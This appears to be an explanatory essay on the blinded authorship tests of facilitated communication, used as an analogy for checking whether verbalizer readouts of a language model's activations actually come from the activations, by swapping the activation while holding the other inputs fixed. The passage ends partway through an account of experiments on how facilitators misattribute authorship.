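# Whose message is it when interpreters read an AI system's internal states: what the blinded tests of facilitated communication teach

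## Facilitated communication, model activations and the question of authorship

Facilitated communication is a technique meant to help people with little or no speech to type. A facilitator holds or steadies the person's hand, wrist or arm while the person picks out letters on a keyboard or printed board. The technique spread through American special education in the early 1990s because the messages were long, grammatical and often moving. Researchers then ran tests in which the facilitator did not know the answer, and the typed answers were almost never right. The facilitators had been writing the messages, and most did not know it.

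Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, now face a similar question. They train language models to describe another model's internal states in ordinary English. The descriptions read well, but a reader cannot tell from the words alone whether their content came from the internal state or from something else involved in producing them. The analogy with facilitated communication is imperfect. It is useful mainly because researchers in that field worked out how to determine where a message came from.

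### How the method spread

In a simple example of the technique from Education Week (1992), a Ms. Hunt put an index finger under the wrist of a student named Bernard while he haltingly struck the keys. The theory was that many nonspeaking people have normal intelligence and a motor disorder that keeps them from expressing it. The facilitator was supposed to supply the missing control, move the support gradually up the arm to the shoulder, and then withdraw it. *The persistence of fad interventions in the face of negative scientific evidence* (Lilienfeld, Marshall and colleagues, 2014) points out that the disorder, apraxia, is real, but that nobody had shown it stops a person from pointing at letters. Proponents also held that a strap or a mechanical arm rest would not do because the person needed a human being's touch and encouragement, so the theory required a second, literate person at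 the keyboard.

Rosemary Crossley began using facilitated communication in 1977 at St. Nicholas Hospital in Melbourne, an institution for people with intellectual and physical disabilities. She supported the arms of children with severe cerebral palsy and became convinced that several could read and do arithmetic despite little or no teaching. The behaviour analyst Gina Green tells the story in Skeptic's *Facilitated Communication* (1994). Each message involved two people, and observers could not tell by watching how much each contributed. The dispute reached the courts, and one young woman left the institution to live with Crossley. In 1986 Crossley opened a centre to promote the method.

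Douglas Biklen, a professor of special education at Syracuse University, visited in 1989 and spent four weeks observing 21 of the centre's clients. His 1990 article in the *Harvard Educational Review* reported sophisticated conversation from people diagnosed as barely capable of language. Biklen knew about the dispute over authorship and noted that facilitators might be steering without realising it. He still accepted the messages as the clients' own because of indirect signs: spelling errors and turns of phrase that seemed peculiar to each client, facial expressions that suggested understanding, and some typing with very little physical contact. None of these signs came from a test in which the facilitator did not know the answer.

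Within two years Biklen had founded an institute at Syracuse that trained facilitators in workshops, some only a few hours long. At the O.D. Heck Center in Schenectady, New York, three staff members took the training and then taught all three shifts, one of them recalls in Frontline's October 1993 television documentary *Prisoners of Silence*. Facilitation networks existed in 38 states by then, according to the film's narration, which is quoted in *Has FC Changed since the early 1990s?* by Janyce Boynton (2025), a former facilitator. The method is still in use. In some newer variants the helper holds the letter board in the air and does not touch the person, which leaves many ways to cue them.

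Few people wanted to ask who wrote the messages when they were poems and algebra. But families and institutions also used facilitated messages to decide where adults lived and what medical treatment they had, and psychologists revised diagnoses after giving intelligence tests with a facilitator at the keyboard. Some messages alleged sexual abuse, often in explicit detail. An accused parent might have to leave home or face criminal charges, and the police would question the alleged victim through the facilitator.

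Green, in Skeptic, separates the question of who made an abuse allegation through facilitated communication from the question of whether the abuse happened. Solid evidence of abuse would not show who made the allegation, since a facilitator can guess right. Some courts in Australia, Canada and the United States decided that authorship needed its own controlled test. The author, in this sense, is the party whose information determined the content of the message, regardless of who pressed the keys or whether anyone was dishonest.

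### Betsy, Janyce Boynton and the key

In 1992 Boynton was a speech therapist in Maine, working with Betsy Wheaton, a 16-year-old with autism who did not speak. A colleague had introduced Boynton to the method. She had doubts at first, so she took a formal two-day course. It was mostly lectures, and the trainees practised on one another, she told The Daily Orange (*How facilitators control words typed in facilitated communication without realizing*, 2016). Betsy seemed to hold conversations through her. Then messages appeared that suggested sexual abuse at home.

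A police officer and a state counsellor interviewed Betsy with Boynton facilitating, and more specific questions produced graphic descriptions. The authorities took Betsy and her brother from their parents. The lawyer appointed to look after Betsy's interests wanted to know whose words these were, and Howard Shane, a specialist in communication aids at Boston Children's Hospital, came to test Betsy and Boynton.

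Shane showed Betsy and Boynton pictures of familiar objects. On some trials both saw the same picture, and on others each saw a different one. Vyse reports in *An Artist with a Science-Based Mission* that the typed answer matched Boynton's picture every time. Shane also asked about everyday things that Betsy would know and Boynton did not, such as the colour of the family's car, and all of those answers were wrong.

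ScienceNordic's *Ouija board study highlights ineffective treatment for autism* describes another trial. The tester took Betsy away from Boynton and gave her a key to hold while talking to her about keys. When Betsy came back, the pair could not type what she had seen. The tester then showed the key to both of them and asked again, and they quickly answered that it was a key.

The second half of that trial matters as much as the first, because it showed that Betsy and Boynton could type the word in that room, with that tester present, once Boynton knew it. The trial alone doesn't rule out that Betsy might have forgotten the key or needed reminding. The picture trials do rule this out, because forgetting might lead to silence or a random word, but not to the name of the picture that only Boynton had seen.

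The children went home. Boynton accepted the result, gave up the method and persuaded the school system to ban it. Looking back, she thought the allegation had arisen because Betsy had begun to hit and scratch her, and special education staff often put such a sudden change down to trouble at home. Boynton came to think Betsy was more likely objecting to having her hand held. If so, Betsy was communicating by hitting and scratching, and the typed messages drew attention away from that.

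Doubting that Betsy wrote the typed messages did not mean doubting that she had something to express. *Whose Voice Is It?*, a guide for families by the speech-language pathologist Tatyana Elleseff (2026), says, "Presuming competence does not mean presuming authorship." Similarly, an AI model's internal states may be full of information even when a particular description of them uses none of it.

### Tokens, layers and activations

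Before a language model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model then passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list for every token from that token's previous list and, in the usual design, the lists of the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

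An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. The model under study is called the target model. If a target model of modest size has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each, a text of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers.

Whatever scheme those numbers follow arose as training adjusted the model until its predictions were good, without anyone assigning the numbers meanings. A concept is usually spread over many numbers, each of which usually helps represent many other things too. A person therefore learns nothing from a printed activation without a decoder, which is any method that turns activations into a statement about the model's internal state. That statement is called a readout.

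The simplest decoders are small classifiers. A researcher collects activations from, say, French and English texts, and fits one weight for each number in an activation so that the weighted sum is high for French and low for English. The decoder's only output is a score for that one distinction. A verbalizer, which is itself a language model, is far more flexible. It receives an activation as part of its input, usually with a question or instruction, and writes its answer in prose. The two most relevant kinds here are activation oracles and natural language autoencoders.

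Defenders of facilitated communication sometimes bring up Stephen Hawking, who also depended on a device and whose authorship nobody questioned. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *Who Is Doing the Pointing When Communication Is Facilitated?* replies that Hawking's machine registered a twitch of the cheek that he controlled, whereas a facilitator is a person "with a mind of their own". A small classifier is closer to Hawking's switch, because although it can be wrong, it has no stock of sentences to draw on. A verbalizer is more flexible, but it is also more like a facilitator, because it was trained on a great deal of text and can always produce something plausible.

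### Six possible sources of a readout

In an invented example, the target model is a customer service assistant reading a complaint about a late parcel. An analyst, the person or AI agent who runs the study and reports the finding, takes the activation at layer 20 for the last token and passes it to a verbalizer. The verbalizer outputs that the model is preparing an apology and suspects that the customer is lying about the delivery date.

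The apology is no surprise. The suspicion is the kind of finding that someone might act on. What the analyst ends up reporting can be written as one function of six arguments:

r = F(a, x, q, k, s, c)

Here r is the readout, and each of the other letters is a place the suspicion could have come from.

- *a* is the activation. The target model may really represent the customer as a liar, and the numbers carry that.
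- *x* is the input text. Perhaps the complaint gives two different dates, and the verbalizer or the analyst has seen it.
- *q* is the question put to the verbalizer. "What does the model suspect?" takes it for granted that there is a suspicion.
- *k* is the verbalizer's trained knowledge. It has learned that complaints about parcels often turn into arguments over dates, and can fill that in unprompted.
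- *s* stands for the decoding settings: how much randomness goes into the choice of words, how long the answer may run, how strongly the activation is fed in. Another draw might have left the suspicion out.
- *c* stands for the analyst's choices, such as which layer and token to read, which of forty readouts to quote, and whether "suspects" means anything more than "has noticed two dates".

A single sentence can have more than one of these sources, so it is best to ask about authorship claim by claim. The apology might come from *k* and the suspicion from *a*, or the other way round.

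Fluent prose doesn't help narrow the list of explanations. An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. A verbalizer has learned to write fluent descriptions and will generally write one whatever it receives, even random numbers, so fluency is about equally likely whether or not the activation contributed anything. In facilitated communication, fluency was, if anything, evidence that the facilitator was the author. Shane told Frontline that the typed sentences were complete, with correct tenses and accurate spelling, and that this was far out of line with anything found before. Some of the children were five or six years old. Such sentences are unremarkable for a literate adult, and a literate adult was holding the child's hand. Biklen concluded from the same fluency that the science of autism was wrong.

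Biklen's subtler signs of authorship also have counterparts in activation readouts. Readouts vary from text to text and include details that fit each one, as the spelling errors seemed to fit each client. But a verbalizer that has access to the text, or can infer it from the question, would produce that variety without using the activation.

### Changing only the activation

The authorship test is to change *a*, hold the other five arguments fixed, and see whether the readout follows. In the parcel case, the researcher would run the target model on a second complaint, one that gives it no reason for suspicion, and take the activation *a′* from the same layer and the corresponding token. The verbalizer then gets *a′* with everything else as it was, including the first complaint if it had that in view before. The comparison is between

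F(a, x, q, k, s, c) and F(a′, x, q, k, s, c).

If the suspicion comes and goes with the activation over many such pairs, the activation supplied it, but if it turns up in both, something else did. This is the picture test with the verbalizer in Boynton's role. The verbalizer is given one complaint and the activation from another, and its answer shows which one it used.

A readout follows the activation only if, when the activation is replaced, the readout changes to match the new one. Replacing the activation with noise may well alter the readout, but that shows only that the verbalizer is sensitive to its input. If the verbalizer's settings allow randomness, a single pair of readouts is weak evidence, because two runs on the same activation can also differ.

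Ordinary use of a verbalizer cannot replace this experiment, however many readouts it produces. The target model computes the activation from the text, so the two change together, and a readout that tracks one will appear to track the other. An experimenter has to break this link deliberately, as Shane did when he showed two people different pictures.

The machine version of the test is easier to run in some respects. A researcher can swap an activation exactly and repeat the trial thousands of times, and nobody can blame a failure on nervousness in front of a sceptic. Knowing the right answer is harder. The object in Betsy's test was visibly a key, but researchers can't see what an activation contains before decoding it. Unless they put the content there themselves, they have to infer what a correct readout would be.

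Green's two questions are separate here too. A readout can follow the activation faithfully and still be false about what the target model is doing. It can also be true but add nothing new, because activations retain much of the text that produced them. A verbalizer may recover the complaint from the activations, pick out the two dates itself, and attribute the suspicion to the target model.

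## How blinded tests showed that facilitators wrote the messages

### Clever Hans

The basic design goes back to tests of a horse named Hans in Berlin in the early 1900s. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher, gave Hans sums, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission of experts looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans on questions whose answers the questioner didn't know. In one version, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Hans was right nearly every time when the questioner knew the answer, but almost never otherwise.

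Pfungst then found the signal. People who questioned Hans unknowingly bent forward a little to watch the hoof and straightened up very slightly when the count reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping. The blind trials had already shown where the answers came from, which required no theory of how they reached the horse and no accusation against anyone.

Testing a person requires more conditions than testing a horse. Few people objected to the conclusion that a horse couldn't add, but a person who fails to name a picture may know what it is and be unable to produce the word. Most of the extra conditions in the tests of facilitated communication address that possibility.

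### Same picture, different pictures

Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz ran one of the first American studies of facilitated communication at the O.D. Heck Center, where three trained staff members had taught the method to their colleagues. The team picked the 12 residents who were best at facilitated typing and nine staff members who facilitated for them and firmly believed in the method. According to *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a critic's close reading of their 1993 paper, the researchers began the study "with every expectation that it would provide at least some objective evidence" that the messages were valid. The residents all agreed to take part, though they did so through facilitators.

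A screen let the testers show the client or the facilitator a picture that the other couldn't see. Each picture showed a familiar object, and the client's task was to type its name. The paper's abstract, reprinted in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*, describes pictures, though some later accounts describe questions played through headphones. In one condition, only the client saw a picture, and the client typed with help. In another, the client typed without help. In the third, the client and facilitator each saw a picture at the same time, sometimes the same one and sometimes different ones.

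Without help, the clients could not do the task. When the two pictures differed, the only correct answers named the picture the facilitator had seen. According to the critic's account, none of 180 trials produced a clearly correct response to the client's card. Those trials must all come from the conditions without a shared picture, because pairs named shared pictures correctly (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, 2014, *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*).

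As in Betsy's test, the pairs could type a correct name when client and facilitator saw the same picture, and the trials that gave them different information ruled out nerves or forgetting as the explanation.

Montee, Miltenberger and Wittrock (1995) tested seven clients, whose facilitators had the right information, no information or false information. The typing was correct only when the facilitator had the right information. The false-information condition is useful because it resembles ordinary life, where a facilitator often believes, rightly or wrongly, that they know what the client is trying to say. The researchers paired clients with facilitators they knew, worked in a natural setting and ended a session if the client seemed anxious, according to *Controlled Studies*, a catalogue of trials on a website critical of the method.

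Wearing headphones can lower scores even when the facilitator hears the same questions, as a test of a 29-year-old Australian woman showed. Facilitated messages accusing her family of sexual abuse had twice led to her removal from home. *Facilitated Communication and Children with Disabilities* (Simpson and Myles, 1995) describes how researchers at the Phillip Institute had her usual facilitator record 40 questions whose answers she reportedly knew. When both women heard the questions aloud, eight or nine out of ten typed answers were right. When both heard the same questions through headphones, the score fell to four out of ten. When music played in the facilitator's headphones, the score was zero.

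So headphones alone roughly halved the pair's correct answers, and comparing only the first condition with the last would exaggerate the effect of blinding. The fair baseline is four out of ten. In the remaining condition, the two women heard different questions, and the pair again produced four correct answers, all to questions that only the facilitator had heard.

### Taking away the facilitator, or only the hand

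Even with a screen in place, the facilitator may catch a reflection or a change in the tester's voice. Szempruch and Jacobson (1993) dealt with this by showing 23 clients of a day centre an object while the facilitator was elsewhere, then asking each client to name it with the facilitator's help. This is the simplest form of the message-passing test, in which only the supposed author gets a piece of information and the testers see whether it comes out. It's also close to what people want communication for, which is telling someone something they don't know. Each client had two sessions of three trials, and no client identified an object. However, this test relies more on a client's memory than one in which a picture stays in view.

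Smith, Haas and Belcher (1994) varied both how much help the facilitator gave and whether the facilitator knew the item. According to the abstract on Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, ten adults with autism had two sessions with no help, two with partial help and two with full help, and the facilitator knew the item in half the trials of every session. More help raised the scores only when the facilitator knew the item. If physical help released an ability that the client already had, it should have raised the scores in the other trials too. All but one of the correct answers came with full help, and the other came with partial help.

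A mechanical hand support might replace a facilitator if the client needs only a steady hand. Edelson, Rimland, Berger and Billings (1998) tested one, hoping it would wean students off facilitators. Carol Berger, who served as the facilitator, had more than eight years' experience and lectured on the method, so the team was unlikely to be biased against it. Six students trained with the device for eight weeks. According to *Analysis of “Evaluation of A Mechanical Hand-Support for Facilitated Communication”*, none of them could reliably point to letters or copy words with it. Three did moderately well at pointing to pictures, but they did equally well with no support at all. Another four months with the device made no difference to these results.

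With Berger's hand in place, all six students pointed to pictures, letters and numbers well above chance. She could see the targets too, so those scores do not show whether she or the students chose the answers. Even then, five students with between two and 13 years' experience of facilitation averaged only 30 per cent when copying simple words from cards. The experiment rules out mechanical steadiness as what the students lacked. It cannot rule out touch or encouragement, which proponents think essential. To test those, we have to go back to trials in which a human facilitator provides both but does not know the answer.

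### A student who could answer another way

A positive control is a condition that shows the information is there and the test can be passed. The clearest one in this literature comes from Simon, Toll and Whitehair (1994), and it began as a possible success for facilitation. The researchers had seven students take part in school activities, then gave the facilitators true or false accounts of what the students had done. All four facilitators guided the typing heavily. But according to the abstract on Behaviorist Book Club, one student passed valid information on two trials.

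In 1996, the same researchers published a follow-up with one of the seven students, comparing facilitation with picture exchange, in which a person communicates by handing over picture cards. Neither the facilitator nor the teacher who received the cards knew the answer. Facilitated typing produced no valid communication on any trial. The student answered correctly every time with the cards, and preferred them.

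Forgetting, inattention and unwillingness can't explain that pattern, and neither can a failure to understand the point of telling people things they don't know. Spelling could still be the obstacle, since choosing a card is easier than spelling a word. But a student who couldn't spell the answers wasn't the author of the facilitated spelling either.

Facilitation may even hinder communication. A study using several methods found that some students who answered well on their own did worse once a facilitator joined in. The study called this "abdication". Its abstract, also on Behaviorist Book Club, reports that the facilitators' influence was significant but far less extensive than in other studies. The amount of influence evidently depends on the pair and the task, and some of the typing in ordinary use may not express what either person meant to say.

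### Eleven children in Finland

Saloviita and colleagues tested every regular user of facilitated communication they could find in the comprehensive schools of a Finnish city of about 200,000 people. They looked for every user because supporters can always answer negative results from a few clients by saying that the method works for someone else. The 11 children they found attended two schools and had one to three years' experience with the method. Based on the facilitated messages, school staff regarded six of them as intellectually normal or better.

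The tester was the schools' own speech therapist, a co-author who had worked with all the children before. Most sessions took place in her usual room, without screens or headphones. She held sheets of paper out of the facilitator's view or asked the facilitator to close their eyes, and watched to make sure they did. The schools chose the facilitators they considered most successful.

| Task | What the facilitator knew | Correct or partly correct answers |
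|---|---|---|
| Naming less familiar objects | Saw the object | 93% |
| Naming familiar objects | Nothing | 2% |
| Naming familiar objects again | Saw the object | 83% |
| Reading words | Saw the same words | 18 of 28 |
| Reading words | Saw different words | 2 of 72 |
| Naming pictures | Saw different pictures | 0 of 34 |
| Describing pictures | Had one loosely related word | 0 of 35 |

In total, the answers were right 81 times out of 100 when the facilitator knew them and 3 times out of 190 when the facilitator did not. The rows for familiar objects are especially hard to explain unless the facilitators wrote the answers. The children had the same toy car, doll, ball and watch both times, and the score rose from 2 to 83 per cent when the facilitators could look. A second encounter might help a little, but answers about the less familiar objects were already 93 per cent correct on a first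 encounter.

In the 72 reading trials where the child and the facilitator had different words, the facilitator's word was typed 35 times. Even if a child had a one in ten chance of typing that word without any help from the facilitator, which is surely too high, chance would produce about seven matches.

In the description task, the facilitator got a word that only loosely fitted the child's picture. For a picture of a rabbit asleep in a cage, the word was "sleeps". The typing included "girl sleeps at home" and "girl sleeps in the bed and it is night". Nobody typed anything about a rabbit or a cage. The most fluent child, a boy who wrote quickly and without resistance, would have looked the most convincing in an uncontrolled demonstration. He produced flawless sentences on all four trials, but each was based on the facilitator's word.

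The therapist also asked the children to type their own names while the facilitators kept their eyes closed. None succeeded. Then she turned the paper keyboard face down. Two children turned it back over, while the others kept tapping the blank side as their facilitators guided them.

Two of the children could write by themselves, and their results supply another positive control, because facilitation stopped them from spelling words they could write alone. One girl named all four pictured objects aloud and wrote the words correctly without help, but when a facilitator supported her hand, she typed strings such as "mj loho". A boy who could write his name with a pen typed it as "gåujy" when his facilitator's eyes were shut.

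### Who judges the typing

Saloviita and colleagues scored generously when they counted the three successes out of 190 as correct or partly correct. In one, a pair typed "pocketknife" for a pocketknife, but they had just typed the same word for a ball. In another, the child's card read "a boy eats" and the response was "boy boy", a press of the yes button, and "drives". In the third, the response was "end of writing", and the right word, "watch", appeared only after the therapist asked for more.

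Facilitated typing is often full of errors, so judges must interpret it. A judge who knows that the client saw a ball will read "bll" as "ball", but one who knows that the facilitator saw a bell may be just as sure that it means "bell". Blind scoring prevents this by not telling the judge the condition or, ideally, who saw which item. In the Finnish study, an outsider who knew neither the conditions nor the purpose scored 26 per cent of the responses and agreed with the researchers on 99 per cent of them. Hirshoren and Gregory (1995) used blind raters with 22 clients, and only 2 of 192 responses could have come from the clients, according to *Controlled Studies*.

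Blinded tests must also allow for guessing. When Cabay (1994) tested four clients, 95 per cent of the answers were correct if the facilitator knew the item and 19 per cent if the facilitator did not. The facilitators knew the pool of items from which the questions came, so the 19 per cent may reflect their guesses rather than a weak signal from the clients. A score above zero therefore means little until someone has worked out what an informed guesser would get.

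### Studies with better results for facilitation

A few controlled studies did report clients passing on information that their facilitators lacked. Olney (2001), in *Evidence of Literacy in Individuals Labeled with Mental Retardation*, summarises several. Cardinal and colleagues (1996) let clients practise typing words they had seen while the facilitator was out of the room. Some succeeded, and scores rose with practice. Weiss and colleagues (1996) tested a boy with autism who gave specific answers about stories he had heard in the facilitator's absence. Sheehan and Matuozzi (1996) found that 10 per cent of what their clients disclosed had been unknown to the facilitators.

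*Controlled Studies* omits all three of these studies, which makes the record look more consistent than it is. The three studies also have weaknesses. Practice should help a client who finds the task strange, as Cardinal and colleagues supposed, but it should also help a facilitator learn which words tend to come up. Mismatched trials after practice would distinguish these two effects. In a test like the one Weiss and colleagues ran, a question about a story can reveal part of the story, and any questioner who knows the rest could give cues, as von Osten did. The 10 per cent that Sheehan and Matuozzi report needs a baseline, because people who know a client well will sometimes guess a true detail they had never been told.

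Olney took care to make her own experiment comfortable. Nine clients played a vocabulary game on a computer, choosing one of four definitions for each word. Olney turned the monitor so that the facilitator couldn't see it during the blind trials. The clients decided whether to start a blind trial and when to stop. Four of the nine scored significantly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. One of them, Deb, got 9 out of 13 in one session and 9 out of 16 in another.

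Those scores are too high to dismiss as luck, but Olney sat beside the pair and could see the screen, the client and the facilitator. She thought accidental cueing unlikely but admitted that it was possible, and with only four keys to choose from, a very slight cue would be enough. She also gave the four successful clients ten items without facilitation. Gary got five right, Deb got one, and the other two got three and none. Gary already had a record of some reading ability, so he may well have been answering for himself. Olney called her evidence of literacy "circumscribed", which seems fair. A repeat with nobody in the room who knew the answers would have been much stronger evidence.

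The critics' own catalogue also contains a few doubtful positive results, such as 3 of 18 clients in a conference paper by Marks and colleagues (1993) and 2 of 8 in a study by Crews and colleagues (1995) that had not excluded other explanations. None of these reports describes a client who succeeded and then kept succeeding under tighter controls. Simon and colleagues retested one student who had appeared to succeed, and the student did not succeed again.

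### Anxiety, missing words and hostile settings

Defenders of the method have objected to blind testing from the start. Biklen and a colleague argued in 1991 that a test implies doubt about the client's competence and so breaks the trust that the typing depends on. Heyworth, Chan and Lawson (2022), in *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, add that nonspeaking autistic people may be anxious, overwhelmed by noise and light, or unsettled by an unfamiliar room and task. They also suspect that researchers who expect incompetence design tests that will find it, and say that studies that make allowances for autistic participants have been more likely to support the clients' authorship.

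Tests can be frightening, and the Australian woman's scores show that headphones can affect performance. But anxiety should affect the shared trials as well as the mismatched ones, particularly when a client can't tell which kind of trial it is. It should also produce blanks, muddled answers and random mistakes, and it doesn't explain why a nervous client would type the facilitator's word. Even in the comfortable setting in Finland, where the tester was a therapist the children knew, only 3 of 190 answers were correct.

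A more specific objection is that autistic clients have trouble finding words. On this view, a client who can hold a conversation may recognise a cup but be unable to retrieve the word "cup" on demand. Vazquez (1995) tested this idea with three clients, in tasks that included retrieving words and handling objects, and did not confirm it. The testing took the form of a game and lasted five months. Some answers were fluent but wrong. One client looking at a banana typed "little green garbage truck", which doesn't look like trouble finding the word "banana".

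Moore, Donovan and Hudson (1993) did not require exact words. Five clients took part in an activity and then had a facilitated conversation about it with someone who hadn't been there. The conversations contained no evidence that the clients were the authors. Saloviita and colleagues also accepted approximate descriptions and near-synonyms, but their object trials provide the simplest reply to the word-finding objection. A client's word-finding problem shouldn't come and go depending on whether the facilitator's eyes are open.

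Lack of training is a harder explanation to rule out. Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020), in *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*, observe that speaking children get years of practice in telling listeners things they don't know. Nonspeaking children get little, and when they learn to type with assistance, the lessons usually cover material the assistant knows. A client might therefore be able to discuss a lesson but not understand what a message-passing test requires. At least one client who failed with facilitation had no such difficulty when using picture exchange, and Eberlin and colleagues (1993) found no unexpected literacy in 21 clients even after 20 hours of training in facilitation. That training didn't include practice in passing messages, however, so lack of practice may still help explain trials where the only result is failure. It doesn't explain why the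 facilitator's answer appears in mismatched trials.

Heyworth and colleagues also cite more than 100 peer-reviewed articles in favour of facilitated communication, against about 40 quantitative studies opposed to it. Many of the favourable articles analyse typing produced while the facilitator knew the subject under discussion. More articles of this kind would not show who wrote the messages, just as more performances by von Osten's horse Hans for people who knew the answers would not have shown that he could do arithmetic. Saloviita and colleagues found that, among the validation studies published since 1999, every controlled message-passing study had gone against the method and every uncontrolled observational study had supported it. Defenders blame the split on artificial testing, but it is also what we would expect if the facilitators wrote the messages.

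### Letterboards, eye movements and writing style

The debate has since moved to letterboard methods, the best known of which are the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate. In these methods, the assistant doesn't touch the client but still holds the board, watches the client's finger and decides when a letter counts.

Jaswal and colleagues studied nine young autistic adults who had used letterboards for at least two years and three months. An assistant read an article aloud, and the participants answered 24 questions about it while wearing eye-tracking glasses. They pointed to about one letter per second, and 94 per cent of the letters were correct for the words they were spelling. On average, they looked at 71 per cent of the correct letters before pointing to them, usually about half a second ahead. They slowed down at the start of each word and sped up on common pairs of letters,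 as practised typists do.

The argument from these figures is that cueing would be too slow. The assistant would have to signal one letter out of 26, and the participant would have to notice the signal, decode it and act on it, for strings of 20 letters or more. This is a serious argument, better than any Biklen offered in 1990, and it makes crude prompting unlikely. But a pair with years of practice may need much less than a full signal for every letter. English spelling narrows the choices after the first letter or two, and a small movement of the board could then be enough to indicate the right one.

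The other measurements are weaker evidence of who wrote the messages than they seem. An assistant composing the sentence would also pause between words and move faster through familiar pairs of letters, and the client's pointing would follow that rhythm. A client might look at a letter half a second before their finger reaches it because they chose it or because they had just picked up a cue. Critics of the study, including the linguist Katharine Beals, have objected that it could easily have tested authorship directly but did not. The assistant knew the material from reading the article aloud. Someone else could have read it while the assistant waited outside, and a stand could have held the board.

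Jaswal and colleagues concluded that cueing was an unlikely explanation. They wrote that the patterns suggested the participants were choosing the letters and conveying their own thoughts, and they called blanket dismissal of assisted communication unwarranted. Heyworth and colleagues cite the same study but say without hedging that it authenticated the users' authorship, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

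Measurements of movement raise a similar difficulty. Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021), in *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, attached accelerometers, which register changes in speed, to the index fingers of a 17-year-old boy and his facilitator. With hand support, the boy's finger usually accelerated first. With support further up the arm, he typed more slowly and did more of the movement himself. The researchers inferred that he was the author or at least a co-author. But the facilitator asked questions herself, and nobody withheld the answers from her. A finger can start moving before another person steers or stops it, and steady pressure need not show up as acceleration at all. The boy could type about 50 words alone, so he may have contributed some of the content, but the order of the movements doesn't show which parts.

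In *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text*, Nicoli, Pavon and colleagues (2023) analysed the style of more than half a million words of Italian text typed with facilitators at two centres. At one centre, seven clients who had all typed with the same facilitator still differed in style. At the other, clients' styles remained detectable when they changed facilitators. The researchers describe the texts as co-authored only in their patterns of language, and say their method can't determine whose thoughts the texts express.

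The patterns have other possible explanations. A facilitator may adopt a different manner for each client, as a novelist does for each character, and facilitators at one centre may know a client's earlier texts and imitate them without meaning to. Or the clients may influence spelling and word choice while the facilitators supply the content. A message-passing test could distinguish some of these possibilities, but the researchers worked from archived texts, so they could not control what each client and facilitator knew.

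As of 2026 the letterboard methods still lack that test. A recent review led by Ralf Schlosser, a specialist in communication aids, found no adequate test of authorship. Practitioners have resisted rigorous testing, according to *Critiques of Facilitated Communication*, which also lists an article arguing that proponents' anecdotes about passing messages are consistent with complete control by the assistant. The results from hand-held typing mean that letterboard users' authorship needs evidence from trials in which the assistant does not know the answer. Those results do not prove that assistants write every letterboard user's messages, particularly since the cues would have to travel by another route.

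## Why facilitators did not notice that they were the authors

Hundreds of facilitators reported a strong impression that the messages came from their clients, and it is unlikely that so many people were lying. How could someone compose a paragraph letter by letter and sincerely believe that another person had written it?

*Clever Hands* (Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, 2003) describes two steps where earlier explanations had described one strange process. The facilitator produces an intelligent answer from their own knowledge, then credits it to the client. Wegner and colleagues suspected that the first step was quite ordinary and that the mistake lay in the second. On their view, people have no direct knowledge that they caused an action and infer it from clues: they see whose hand moved, feel their own muscles, and notice that they thought of the action just before it happened. With two people's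 hands at one keyboard, it is hard to see who is doing what, and feedback from the muscles is faint even in good conditions. A facilitator who thinks of a word just before it appears can still believe that the client typed it, because the client is another possible cause.

### Trying to answer at random

Facilitators had instructions not to contribute anything of their own. To test whether people can follow such an instruction, Wegner and colleagues gave 64 Harvard students a simpler one, to answer yes-or-no questions as randomly as possible. Each student sat alone at a computer with the monitor off, listened to a tape and pressed a key after each question. Twenty questions were easy, such as whether a triangle has three sides. Eight were hard, such as whether Alfred Hitchcock ate meat. Random answers would be right about half the time. The students answered 82 per cent of the easy questions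 and 54 per cent of the hard ones correctly.

To check whether the participants had misunderstood the task, the researchers gave another 16 people a fuller explanation, advice to flip a coin in their heads and a five-minute discussion of randomness. This group scored 64 per cent on easy questions, lower than before but still well above its 48 per cent on hard ones. Dunham and Mansfield, in *Can we ignore our own knowledge?*, later repeated the experiment and had students write out the instructions in their own words. They dropped nine students who got the instructions wrong, and the rest scored 82.5 per cent on easy questions and 46.8 per cent on hard ones. However, the scores on easy questions fell into two clusters, so some people may be able to set their knowledge aside.

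The Harvard students were partly aware of what they were doing, whereas facilitators are convinced that the answers are someone else's. The students estimated that they had answered 70 per cent of all the questions correctly, and the true figure was 74 per cent.

In a second experiment, with 60 students, some could win $50 for giving the most random answers. Neither the prize nor a demand to respond within two seconds made a significant difference to the answers. The prize did change how well the students thought they had scored. Those trying to win it estimated that they had got 52 per cent right, when they had got 64 per cent. The others estimated 57 per cent and had got 60. Wegner and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger incentive might have worked, since failing to change a behaviour doesn't prove that it can't be controlled.

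### A partner who heard no questions

The third experiment gave each of nineteen University of Virginia students a partner to whom they could attribute their answers. The partner was secretly a member of the research team. The student placed two fingers on keys marked yes and no, and the partner's fingers rested on top. The experimenter told the student to sense which key the partner wanted to press, rather than answer the questions. The partner was supposed to think of each answer without pressing anything. Both wore headphones, but the partner heard only question numbers and prompts to answer.

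The students answered 87 per cent of the easy questions correctly. When asked afterwards who had influenced the answers, they gave the partner about 36 per cent of the credit on average, although the correct figure was zero. None of the 19 students chose zero, and six gave the partner more than half.

The 87 per cent may reflect sensible guesses about the partner rather than knowledge that slipped out against the students' will. The students had to say what the partner wanted to press, and anyone would expect a fellow student to know that a year doesn't have 15 months. Students who more firmly assumed that the partner knew the easy answers also got more of them right. But such guesses still come from the student's own knowledge, and a facilitator who knows a client well can keep making them.

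### Belief, touch and the credit given to the partner

For the fourth experiment, Wegner and colleagues cut two short films from Frontline's documentary *Prisoners of Silence*. One made facilitated communication look like an accepted innovation, and the other debunked it. Sixty-six students watched one of the films before trying to read a silent partner's fingers. Even those who saw the debunking film were told that the technique might work with people who had no disability. In the fifth experiment, 70 students either touched the partner's fingers or sat nearby and tried to empathise.

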